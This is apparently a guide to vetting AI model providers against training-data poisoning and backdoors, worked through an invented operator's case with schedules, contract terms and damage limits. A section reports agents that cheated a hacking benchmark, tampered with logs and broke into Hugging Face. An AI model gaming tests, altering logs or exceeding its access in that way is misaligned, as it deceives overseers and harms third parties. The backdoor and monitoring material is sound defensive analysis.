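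Audit reports don't provide ongoing monitoring between reviews, because each one covers a period that has already ended. If a control lapsed on 5 July, just after Halden's audit period ended, the lapse would belong in the next report. Merrow would receive that report the following February, after another six-month audit period and two months of writing.

Even if Halden is willing to report serious problems, it has to discover them first. If the problem is at a supplier, Halden also depends on the supplier to investigate and share its findings.

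Halden can replace its hosted model at any time, so the assumption that the model stays the same is weakest there. It is strongest for Orrin, because Merrow controls its own copy of the weights. A yearly review could be enough for Orrin, as long as Merrow watches for news about the model it already has.

For Halden, a better plan is to split the review. Merrow can examine the slow-moving controls once a year and ask a few questions about the data and tests whenever a new model arrives. The questions for a new model could fit on one page:

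- Which datasets and data suppliers are new since the last version?
- When did you first hash each new dataset?
- Which changes to the data skipped the usual approval?
- Which tests for hidden behaviour did you run on this exact version?

### Events that should prompt an early review

Some events should bring a review forward whatever the calendar says. The review can usually be limited to whatever the event might have affected.

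When Halden releases a new model version, Merrow should get answers to the four questions above before it moves tenants' emails to that version. This applies even if Halden describes the version as a minor update, because it may still have had further training.

*A new data supplier* should trigger an early review, and so should a new source of synthetic text or a decision to start training on customers' conversations. Merrow should ask how Halden vetted the supplier and whether Halden reads a sample of each delivery.

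A change of ownership should trigger an early review. NIST includes foreign ownership, control or influence in its supplier reviews. A new owner can also change who has access to the data, or merge two companies' systems. Ownership can also change further down the supply chain, where Merrow may not notice. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor, which supplies training data to large AI developers, bought the AI-training start-up Deeptune in July. If Deeptune supplied Halden, one of Halden's suppliers would have a new owner without any change at Halden.

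Merrow should follow up if more than a year has passed since the end of the audited period and no new audit report has arrived. Halden may offer a *bridge letter*, in which its managers state that nothing important has changed since the audit. The letter can cover a gap of a few months, but no auditor has verified it. Merrow should also ask why if a new report has a different auditor or a narrower scope.

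*A security incident.* This could be at Halden, at one of its data suppliers, or in software that either of them uses.

*New information about an attack* should trigger an early review. Someone may disclose a planted page, publish the hash of a compromised dataset, or release a scanner that finds backdoors older scanners missed. This matters most for Orrin's model because people may learn more about its weights even though the weights won't change.

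A change in Merrow's own product should trigger an early review. If Merrow raises the assistant's spending limit tenfold, the assistant becomes much more dangerous than it was when Merrow last reviewed the provider.

With six releases a year and a few other events, Merrow could easily face eight or nine early reviews, which is manageable if most take an afternoon.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

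Two incidents from 2026 show what an early review would have to establish. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and some attempts involved tampering with logs.

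METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. Tampering with other people's training data is therefore an unlikely goal, but agents that were willing to alter logs might have altered other files too.

One agent refused to take part because it suspected another of uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face to run code there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the investigators' report as posted on the forum LessWrong. The agent was guessing, and even if it was right, the datasets were a means of breaking in, and uploading them would not have changed anyone's existing data.

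On this evidence, Merrow should record the incident as an intrusion in which alteration of training data is neither proven nor ruled out. If Orrin had published its model on Hugging Face, Merrow could check its own copy quite easily. A copy downloaded in April would predate the attack. For a copy from August, Merrow could compare the hash with one that Orrin had recorded before July and stored elsewhere.

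Merrow would also need to ask whether Orrin had downloaded any datasets from Hugging Face during or after the attack, which the hash of the finished model can't show.

### The breach at Mercor

The second incident happened at Mercor, a data contractor. The company recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials from the systems that installed it.

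The malicious code was gone within hours of its discovery, but the intruder kept its access to Mercor for much longer. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts, gives the dates of access as 24 to 30 March and confirms that the intruder downloaded data, including personal information. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records.

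It is less clear whether the thieves got any training data. In early April, Nolan described unconfirmed reports that the stolen material might include customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June and described the impact on customer information as very limited, because many customers do the work on their own platforms. That wording suggests some customer information was involved, though Mercor didn't say what kind.

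Mercor didn't say in either document whether anyone had altered data. That omission matters for tampering because some stolen credentials let an intruder change files as well as copy them. The public record contains evidence that personal data and perhaps some customer information were stolen, but it leaves open whether anyone changed the training data.

The large customers acted before their next scheduled review. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach also led to investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor's own findings came 87 days after the intruder lost access. A customer that asked in April would have learned little about the breach, but it could have stopped using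 new deliveries until it knew more.

If Halden bought fine-tuning data from Mercor, Merrow should ask when each delivery arrived. If Halden received one on 20 March and hashed it that day, the intruder at Mercor couldn't have changed Halden's copy, and Halden could use the hash to show that nobody had changed it since. A delivery on 2 April would be more worrying, because it may have been on Mercor's systems during the intrusion and Halden would have no earlier hash to compare it with. Halden could ask the experts who wrote the answers to confirm a sample of them, or have its own staff read the whole delivery if it was small enough.

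Merrow can ask these questions only if it knows that Halden uses Mercor. Even if Halden keeps its list of data suppliers secret, it could agree to answer yes or no when a particular supplier reports a breach. (What it must tell customers without being asked depends on the contract and the law.)

### Noticing an unannounced change in a hosted model

Halden might also change its model without telling anyone. Providers often offer a general model name that always leads to the newest version and a dated name that is supposed to stay the same. As a first precaution, Merrow should request the dated name. It should also record the version that Halden's system reports with each reply and set an alert for any change.

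This works only if Halden labels its versions honestly and consistently. As an independent check, Merrow can keep a fixed set of prompts, send them regularly and compare the replies with earlier ones. It should turn the model's randomness down as far as the interface allows. The wording may still vary a little, because small differences in how servers group and process requests can affect the result. Merrow should therefore compare decisions and averages, such as the contractor chosen, the price accepted and the length of the reply. Token probabilities, if Halden provides them, can reveal a change even when the words stay the same.

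Suppose Merrow sends 200 old repair requests every morning, and one contractor normally gets 30% of the bookings. If each booking were a separate random draw, the standard error of the difference between two mornings would be

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

A jump from 30% to 45% is more than three standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference of at least three standard errors about once in 370 mornings, so an alarm set at that level would go off by mistake about once a year. An alarm set at two standard errors would do so about every three weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

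Smaller changes are harder to detect. Merrow would need to send about 1,500 requests each morning for a five-point shift to reach three standard errors. It may need fewer, because the same request usually gets the same contractor when the randomness is low. Merrow can measure the normal variation during the first month and set the alarm accordingly.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the cause could be new weights, a new hidden instruction, a stricter content filter or a cheaper way of running the same model. None of these is evidence of tampering. Merrow should ask Halden what changed and hold expensive bookings for staff approval in the meantime. It should start an early review if Halden reports a new model or doesn't answer.

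Like other tests that only send requests, this one would probably miss a backdoor with a trigger, but it can still show Merrow that its last assessment may no longer apply to the model it is using.

NIST's control SA-10 goes further by having the buyer require the developer to document its changes and make only those the buyer has approved. A government department might get such terms from a supplier, but Halden won't let a property-software company veto its releases. Merrow could more realistically ask Halden to keep the old version available for a few weeks after each release, giving Merrow time to test the new one.

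Merrow should record the hash of Orrin's model weights and check it whenever the software starts, in case someone with access to the rented machines replaces the file. Merrow should also turn off any setting that automatically downloads the latest version.

### A schedule by level of risk

The schedule below draws on the standards, the calculations and the two incidents, but no standard prescribes it. Every level gets at least a yearly review, and the depth of that review and the amount of checking between reviews vary by level. Similarly, Cloud Security Alliance auditors ask whether a model's risk profile determines how often and how deeply a provider audits it.

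| Risk | Typical use | Full review of the provider | Before using a new version | Between reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | The model writes drafts and staff read each one before sending it | Yearly, from documents | Ordinary quality tests | Follow news of incidents |
| Medium | The model reads private messages or spends money within a limit | Yearly, with some records traced to their source | The four questions, plus tests on the operator's own tasks | Send the fixed prompts weekly, and ask about new suppliers after six months |
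| High | The model can move large sums or affect people's safety or legal rights | Yearly, by an independent assessor | The same, plus scans for hidden behaviour and a named person's approval | Send the fixed prompts daily, and ask about changes every quarter |

The triggers for an early review apply at every risk level, though a low-risk operator may only need to read the provider's statement and decide whether to keep using the model. An operator using open weights chooses when to install a new version, so it can finish the checks first, but one using a hosted model may have to finish them before the provider retires the old version.

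Merrow's assistant is a medium risk as long as the spending limit stays low and staff handle anything involving gas or fire safety. Merrow should move its yearly review of Halden from October to September, soon after the audit report for January to June arrives, and send the short list of supplier questions in March.

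## Contract terms, legal duties and the decision to accept a provider

The review schedule depends on Halden answering Merrow's questions, which Halden must do only if a contract or law requires it. Mondaq's guide to AI contracts for manufacturers lists useful clauses, most of which would suit Merrow too. The published terms of large providers show how many of these clauses an ordinary customer gets.

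The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 and OpenAI's Services Agreement from May 2025. A new OpenAI agreement replaced the latter on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, so some details may now differ.

### Useful clauses and what large providers offer

Merrow should first ask for a list of the sources of Halden's training data, with a promise that the list is materially accurate and complete. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises customers such a list. If a provider refuses, Mondaq suggests escrow, a third-party security review, or tiered disclosure, in which fewer people see the most sensitive details, under stricter confidentiality. In escrow, a neutral party holds the list and releases it in circumstances named in the contract. Escrow would suit Merrow because it needs the list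 mainly after somebody has found a planted page. Halden would have to update the escrowed copy for every new model.

Merrow also needs prompt notice of incidents. In security commitments from November 2024, OpenAI promises to notify customers of personal data breaches. A clause like that wouldn't oblige a provider to report an intruder who altered training data without touching any customer's personal data. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require its own suppliers to give written notice within 48 hours of an actual or suspected incident, and define incidents to include unauthorised alteration of OpenAI's data. Merrow could borrow this wording and add training data to it.

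A separate clause in the 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. Customers then have five business days to give notice that they are leaving. The deadline was the same in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. A model retrained on poisoned data could still do everything the old one did, and in that case the clause wouldn't apply. Merrow should ask for notice of any further training, and of any new data supplier, before the new version handles tenants' emails.

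OpenAI's 2025 agreement entitles a customer to the latest independent audit report once a year on request. Anthropic offers its SOC 2 Type II report through an online compliance centre. Neither company's terms let an ordinary customer inspect its records, although OpenAI can inspect its own suppliers' records and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. Merrow could rarely afford such an inspection and would gain more from an independent auditor's report, as long as the audit covered the training systems.

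The same duties should bind Halden's suppliers. Otherwise a data contractor could find that somebody had altered a delivery and have no duty to tell Halden. OpenAI requires its suppliers to impose equally strict safeguards on their own subcontractors and to name critical ones on request. Its promise to customers is narrower. OpenAI says it assesses the security of all third parties, but the written safeguards it describes protect customer data, which a contractor who writes example answers may never handle.

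Halden should also agree to keep its records, including the dataset, the hashes and the log of changes, for as long as it sells the model and perhaps two years longer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customer terms do not require this. OpenAI requires its suppliers to keep intrusion-detection logs for at least a year, which would be too short for a public dataset that a provider downloaded two years before training.

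The last of these clauses gives Merrow the right to stay on a fixed version while it checks the next one. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. For example, customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 heard on 30 September 2026 that it would retire on 30 November.

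Notice can be shorter when a model is accessed through an intermediary. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives 14 days' notice in its general schedule, and Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic isn't responsible for a cloud marketplace or for changes to it.

OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety reasons, and Merrow should want that exception, because a provider that discovers tampering ought to withdraw the model quickly. A retirement date doesn't guarantee that the weights behind a version name will stay the same until then, so Merrow should ask for that guarantee separately.

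### Compensation and permission to test

If a provider breaks its promises, Merrow may recover little. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and limits its liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar limit, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If Merrow paid Halden $60,000 a year under terms like these, it could recover at most $60,000 for an honest mistake, even if that mistake led to a missed gas repair that cost Merrow $600,000.

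OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims, and Anthropic's promise extends to claims about its training data. Neither promise would cover a tenant's lawsuit over a crooked booking, because that is not an intellectual property claim. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also requires customers to cover claims related to their own applications, so OpenAI could seek indemnity from the customer in such a lawsuit.

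Some of Merrow's tests might also breach a provider's terms. Anthropic forbids customers to reverse engineer its services. OpenAI's 2025 agreement does too, and it forbids extracting data except as the service permits. Feeding a model's replies back to it to try to make it reveal fine-tuning data could arguably count as reverse engineering or data extraction. Merrow should get Halden's written permission before trying this.

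### Bargaining as a small customer

Merrow probably can't negotiate most of these terms, although large customers can negotiate their own contracts. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) describes a three-year deal that reportedly includes a revenue commitment from ServiceNow, a large business-software company. The deal's terms are secret, so outsiders don't know whether ServiceNow got any say over training data.

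Even the US government works from providers' standard terms. Anthropic's terms for federal buyers limit their data-protection duties to those under federal law but otherwise closely follow the commercial version. The OpenAI agreement that a reseller offers to federal agencies keeps the standard clause on service changes.

A small customer also has to put any concession in the right document. OpenAI's 2025 agreement cancels terms that customers add to their purchase orders and replaces all earlier communications. Under a similar clause, Halden's questionnaire answers would probably have little contractual force. But a signed order form takes priority over OpenAI's general agreement, and most later updates to the agreement don't affect the order form. Merrow should therefore attach the important answers to its order form with Halden.

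It makes sense to ask for the promises that would cost Halden least. Suppose Halden refuses an inspection and a list of sources but agrees to three things:

- It will answer yes or no when Merrow asks whether it uses a supplier that has reported a breach.
- It will tell Merrow within five business days if it confirms that somebody altered the training data of a model Merrow uses.
- It will keep each dated version unchanged and available for six months after it announces a replacement, unless safety requires a faster withdrawal.

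The second promise has a gap, because Halden could take months to confirm an attack. The promise is still better than a duty to report only personal data breaches.

Merrow has more influence over Orrin. Open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties, so downloading the model gives Merrow almost no rights against the lab. But a lab of forty people might welcome $20,000 a year for a support contract, and agree in return to keep its records and report incidents. Orrin may still not be able to pay much compensation, whatever it signs.

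### What the EU AI Act requires

A legal duty helps a small operator because it doesn't depend on how much the operator spends. Suppose Merrow plans to sell its software in Ireland. The EU's AI Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's version with the July 2026 amendments, requires providers of these models to prepare three descriptions for different readers.

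The provider's most detailed set of documents covers training, testing and evaluation, and goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Merrow has no right to see it. A second set is for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, so Merrow could ask for it before signing a contract. The third is a public summary of the content used for training.

The second set is the most useful to Merrow. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires it to include the type and provenance of the training data and the methods of curation, where applicable. But the law also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so Halden could reply with broad categories, such as "licensed news archives" and "public web pages". The list does not require Halden to give dates, hashes or the number of unapproved changes.

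Orrin may have fewer legal duties to Merrow than Halden does. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose systemic risk as defined in the Act. Orrin would still have to publish the summary of its training content.

Article 15 of the Act requires *high-risk* AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks, which manipulate training data or pretrained components. The EU has postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including this one, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a 2028 date for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

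Merrow's repair assistant is probably not high-risk. The stand-alone high-risk categories include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, so Merrow's system might fall into one if Merrow used the model to judge whether applicants could afford the rent. Article 15 would then apply to Merrow, as the company that supplies the system. Merrow would have to show that it had dealt with poisoning in a model Halden trained, and would need Halden's evidence to do so.

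### US procurement rules

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew instructions that had told US federal agencies to collect software suppliers' own statements about secure development. Each agency now decides what to ask for according to the risk. An agency or a private customer can still write the G7's voluntary bill of materials for AI into a contract.

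Some sectors, such as medical devices and connected cars, have firmer rules, though these are not mainly about poisoned training data. Makers of networked medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials, and the agency can refuse to accept an application if the list is inadequate. For connected cars, the Commerce Department first proposed that companies submit such lists every year. After objections that the information was sensitive, it instead required companies to declare that they have checked their supply chains and to provide the records on request.

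Defence rules come closest to addressing training-data tampering. In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering data poisoning among other threats, and to write that framework into its procurement rules. The instruction binds the Pentagon, and Halden would have obligations only once a rule or contract clause applied it to contractors. A company that sells to the military should therefore check the clauses in its own contract.

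The table shows who can receive each document.

| Document | Who may receive it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed technical documentation of a general-purpose model | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | Required, with the open-source exemption |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies, including before they buy | Required, with the open-source exemption |
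| Summary of training content | Anyone | Required, including for open-source models |
| Bill of materials for an AI system | Whoever the supplier agrees to give it to | Voluntary in the G7 guidance |
| Software list for a networked medical device | US Food and Drug Administration | Required |
| Supply-chain records for connected cars | US Commerce Department, on request | Required, but the company can choose the form |
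| Independent audit report | Customers, usually in confidence | Depends on the contract |

### Halden and Orrin against the same criteria

Merrow marks an item *verified* if its own staff or someone independent of the provider checked it, *stated* if it has only the provider's word, and *unknown* if it has no answer. The label describes the evidence, so a verified item can still count against the provider. The findings below are invented. Those for Halden concern the model it trained in May.

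| Criterion | Halden | Orrin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of the data | Stated: broad categories only | Partly verified: an engineer traced twenty documents, but the trail for eleven ended at the publisher of a public dataset |
| Who can change the data | Unknown: Halden won't say how many changes skipped approval | Verified, and weak: four engineers can edit it and nobody reviews their changes |
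| First hash of the collection | Stated: 3 March | Verified, and weak: Orrin recorded no hash until after training |
| Controls over a period | Verified for the customer service, unknown for the training systems | Unknown: no audit |
| Who wrote the synthetic data | Stated: Halden's earlier models | Stated: a model from another company, which Orrin named |
| Tests for hidden behaviour | Stated: nothing found, but Halden never tried its tests on a planted backdoor | Verified: Merrow ran two scans, which found nothing |
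| Fixed version | Stated: six months, in a signed order form | Verified: Merrow holds the file and its hash |
| Notice of tampering | Stated: five business days, in a signed order form | Stated: a promise by email |
| Whether this model is free of tampering | Unknown | Unknown |

Halden's promises remain "stated" even though it signed them, because nobody has yet seen Halden keep them. The signature does give Merrow a claim if Halden breaks them.

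Orrin looks worse on several rows partly because it let Merrow examine its controls. Halden might also have four engineers who can edit the data without review. Merrow can at least plan around Orrin's weakness, for instance by asking Orrin to start reviewing data changes before it trains the next model.

### Why "unknown" should not count as a pass

Many scoring sheets have no place to record a missing answer. The sample assessment in Schwenger's *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* (2024) includes many yes-or-no questions. On questions like these, a busy assessor who has heard nothing bad about a provider may well tick yes.

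Leaving an unanswered question out of the score rewards providers for withholding answers. If ten questions carry equal weight, a provider that answers only four, all of them well, scores 100%, while a provider that answers all ten, eight of them well, scores 80%. The second provider could have matched the first by skipping the two questions it did not answer well.

Counting every unknown as a failure doesn't work either, because both candidates, and probably every other provider, would fail on the last row of the table. Some unknowns are also more worrying than others. Halden has a fair reason to keep its data mixture secret. But a provider that let few changes skip approval would normally be happy to give the number, so Halden's refusal is weak evidence that the number is high, though it could also just be company policy.

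A better rule is to assume the control is missing and ask what could then go wrong. Merrow can go ahead if it can limit the assistant enough to make the harm tolerable. Otherwise, it needs better evidence or should give up that use of the model. In Halden's case, this means planning as though anyone on its staff could have edited the training data last year.

### Limiting the damage from missed tampering

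Merrow's best protection is to take the choice of contractor away from the model. The model can read a tenant's email and work out which trade the job needs and how urgent it is. Ordinary software can then book the next approved contractor on a rota. A model with a backdoor favouring one contractor could then no longer pick that contractor directly. It could still mislabel jobs, for example by calling a dripping tap an emergency if that contractor handles emergencies, but this gives the attacker much less scope.

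Merrow should also restrict the assistant's other permissions, since it doesn't need to see tenants' bank details, add contractors to the approved list or change where payments go. Merrow should limit total spending as well as the price of each job. With a limit of $300 a job and 1,000 jobs a month, a tampered model could still commit $300,000 a month, so a monthly limit for each contractor would help.

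A second model can be used to check the first model's decisions. Suppose a backdoor makes Halden's model wrongly mark 20 of a month's 1,000 requests as emergencies. If the second model labeled 90% of those requests and 5% of the other 980 differently, staff would receive 67 mismatches, a manageable number. The backdoor would have caused 18 of them, or about a quarter.

These rates assume that the second model doesn't share the backdoor. Both providers might have collected the planted pages, or one might have trained on text from the other's model. Merrow should choose a second model from a different provider and ask whose model generated its synthetic data. Merrow should also hide the first model's answer and reasoning from the second, which might otherwise just agree. Both models read the same email, so an instruction hidden in it could mislead them both.

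Human approval works best for decisions where a mistake is serious and a person can recognise it. Merrow's staff should approve all gas and fire safety jobs, and all jobs above the spending limit. They are much less likely to notice a slight preference for one contractor, because each booking looks reasonable by itself. People who approve hundreds of reasonable bookings also tend to stop reading them.

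Merrow can look for that kind of bias in its invoices instead. If 20 of a month's 1,000 invoices were inflated, a random sample of 50 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one. Three monthly samples would raise the chance to over 95%, though staff would need to know the normal price of the work to recognize an inflated invoice.

The provider is unlikely to do any of this for its customers. For its newer agent features, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the customer responsible for the access it grants, the limits it sets and the actions the agent takes. Merrow should also keep each email, the model's reply and the version number for as long as privacy law allows, so that it can search these records if somebody later publishes a trigger. Staff should know how to book repairs without the assistant, so that Merrow can turn it off for a week without serious disruption.

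### Merrow's decision

Schwenger's template ends with a recommendation to proceed, not to proceed, or to proceed with conditions. It also has entries for the owner, deadline and measure of success of each action that reduces a risk. Without these, a provider accepted with conditions can easily end up in use without meeting them.

Merrow accepts Halden for limited uses. Halden's model may draft replies that staff read before sending, sort repair requests by trade and urgency, and trigger bookings of up to $300 through the rota. It may not handle gas or fire safety, choose contractors or touch payment details. Merrow sets three conditions:

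| Action | Owner | Deadline | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the choice of contractor into ordinary software | Head of engineering | Before launch | No test email changes the order of the rota |
| Sample 50 invoices a month | Finance manager | From the first month | Staff compare every sampled price with the agreed rate |
| Ask Halden again about changes that skipped approval | Security lead | Before the contract renews | Halden gives a figure, or Merrow keeps the $300 limit |

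Merrow refuses Orrin's model for the main job but accepts it as the second model, with no power to book or send anything. Merrow also drops its plan to fine-tune the model on four years of correspondence, because a checker can probably manage without that training and because tenants and contractors wrote much of the text.

The choice between the two was close, and the evidence about tampering was not decisive. Merrow has tested Orrin's weights but can't test Halden's, and Orrin answered more questions. Halden won mainly because it signed a duty to report tampering and has an audited service for handling tenants' emails. An operator with engineers who could run and test an open-weight model might reasonably reverse the roles, keeping the same limits on what the main model could do.

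Merrow would have refused Halden altogether if Halden hadn't agreed to label its versions and report confirmed tampering, because without those terms Merrow would have had little chance of knowing when its assessment no longer applied.

Merrow doesn't know that the February pages are in Halden's training data, and nothing in its file would have revealed them. Suppose the pages did create a backdoor, and a tenant's email contains the planted phrase. The model is then biased towards the attacker's contractor, but the job still goes to whoever is next on the rota. The model might still recommend the contractor in a draft reply, and a member of staff might send it without questioning it. When a researcher publishes the pages, Merrow can search its stored emails for the phrase, find the drafts the model wrote in reply, and contact the tenants who received them.
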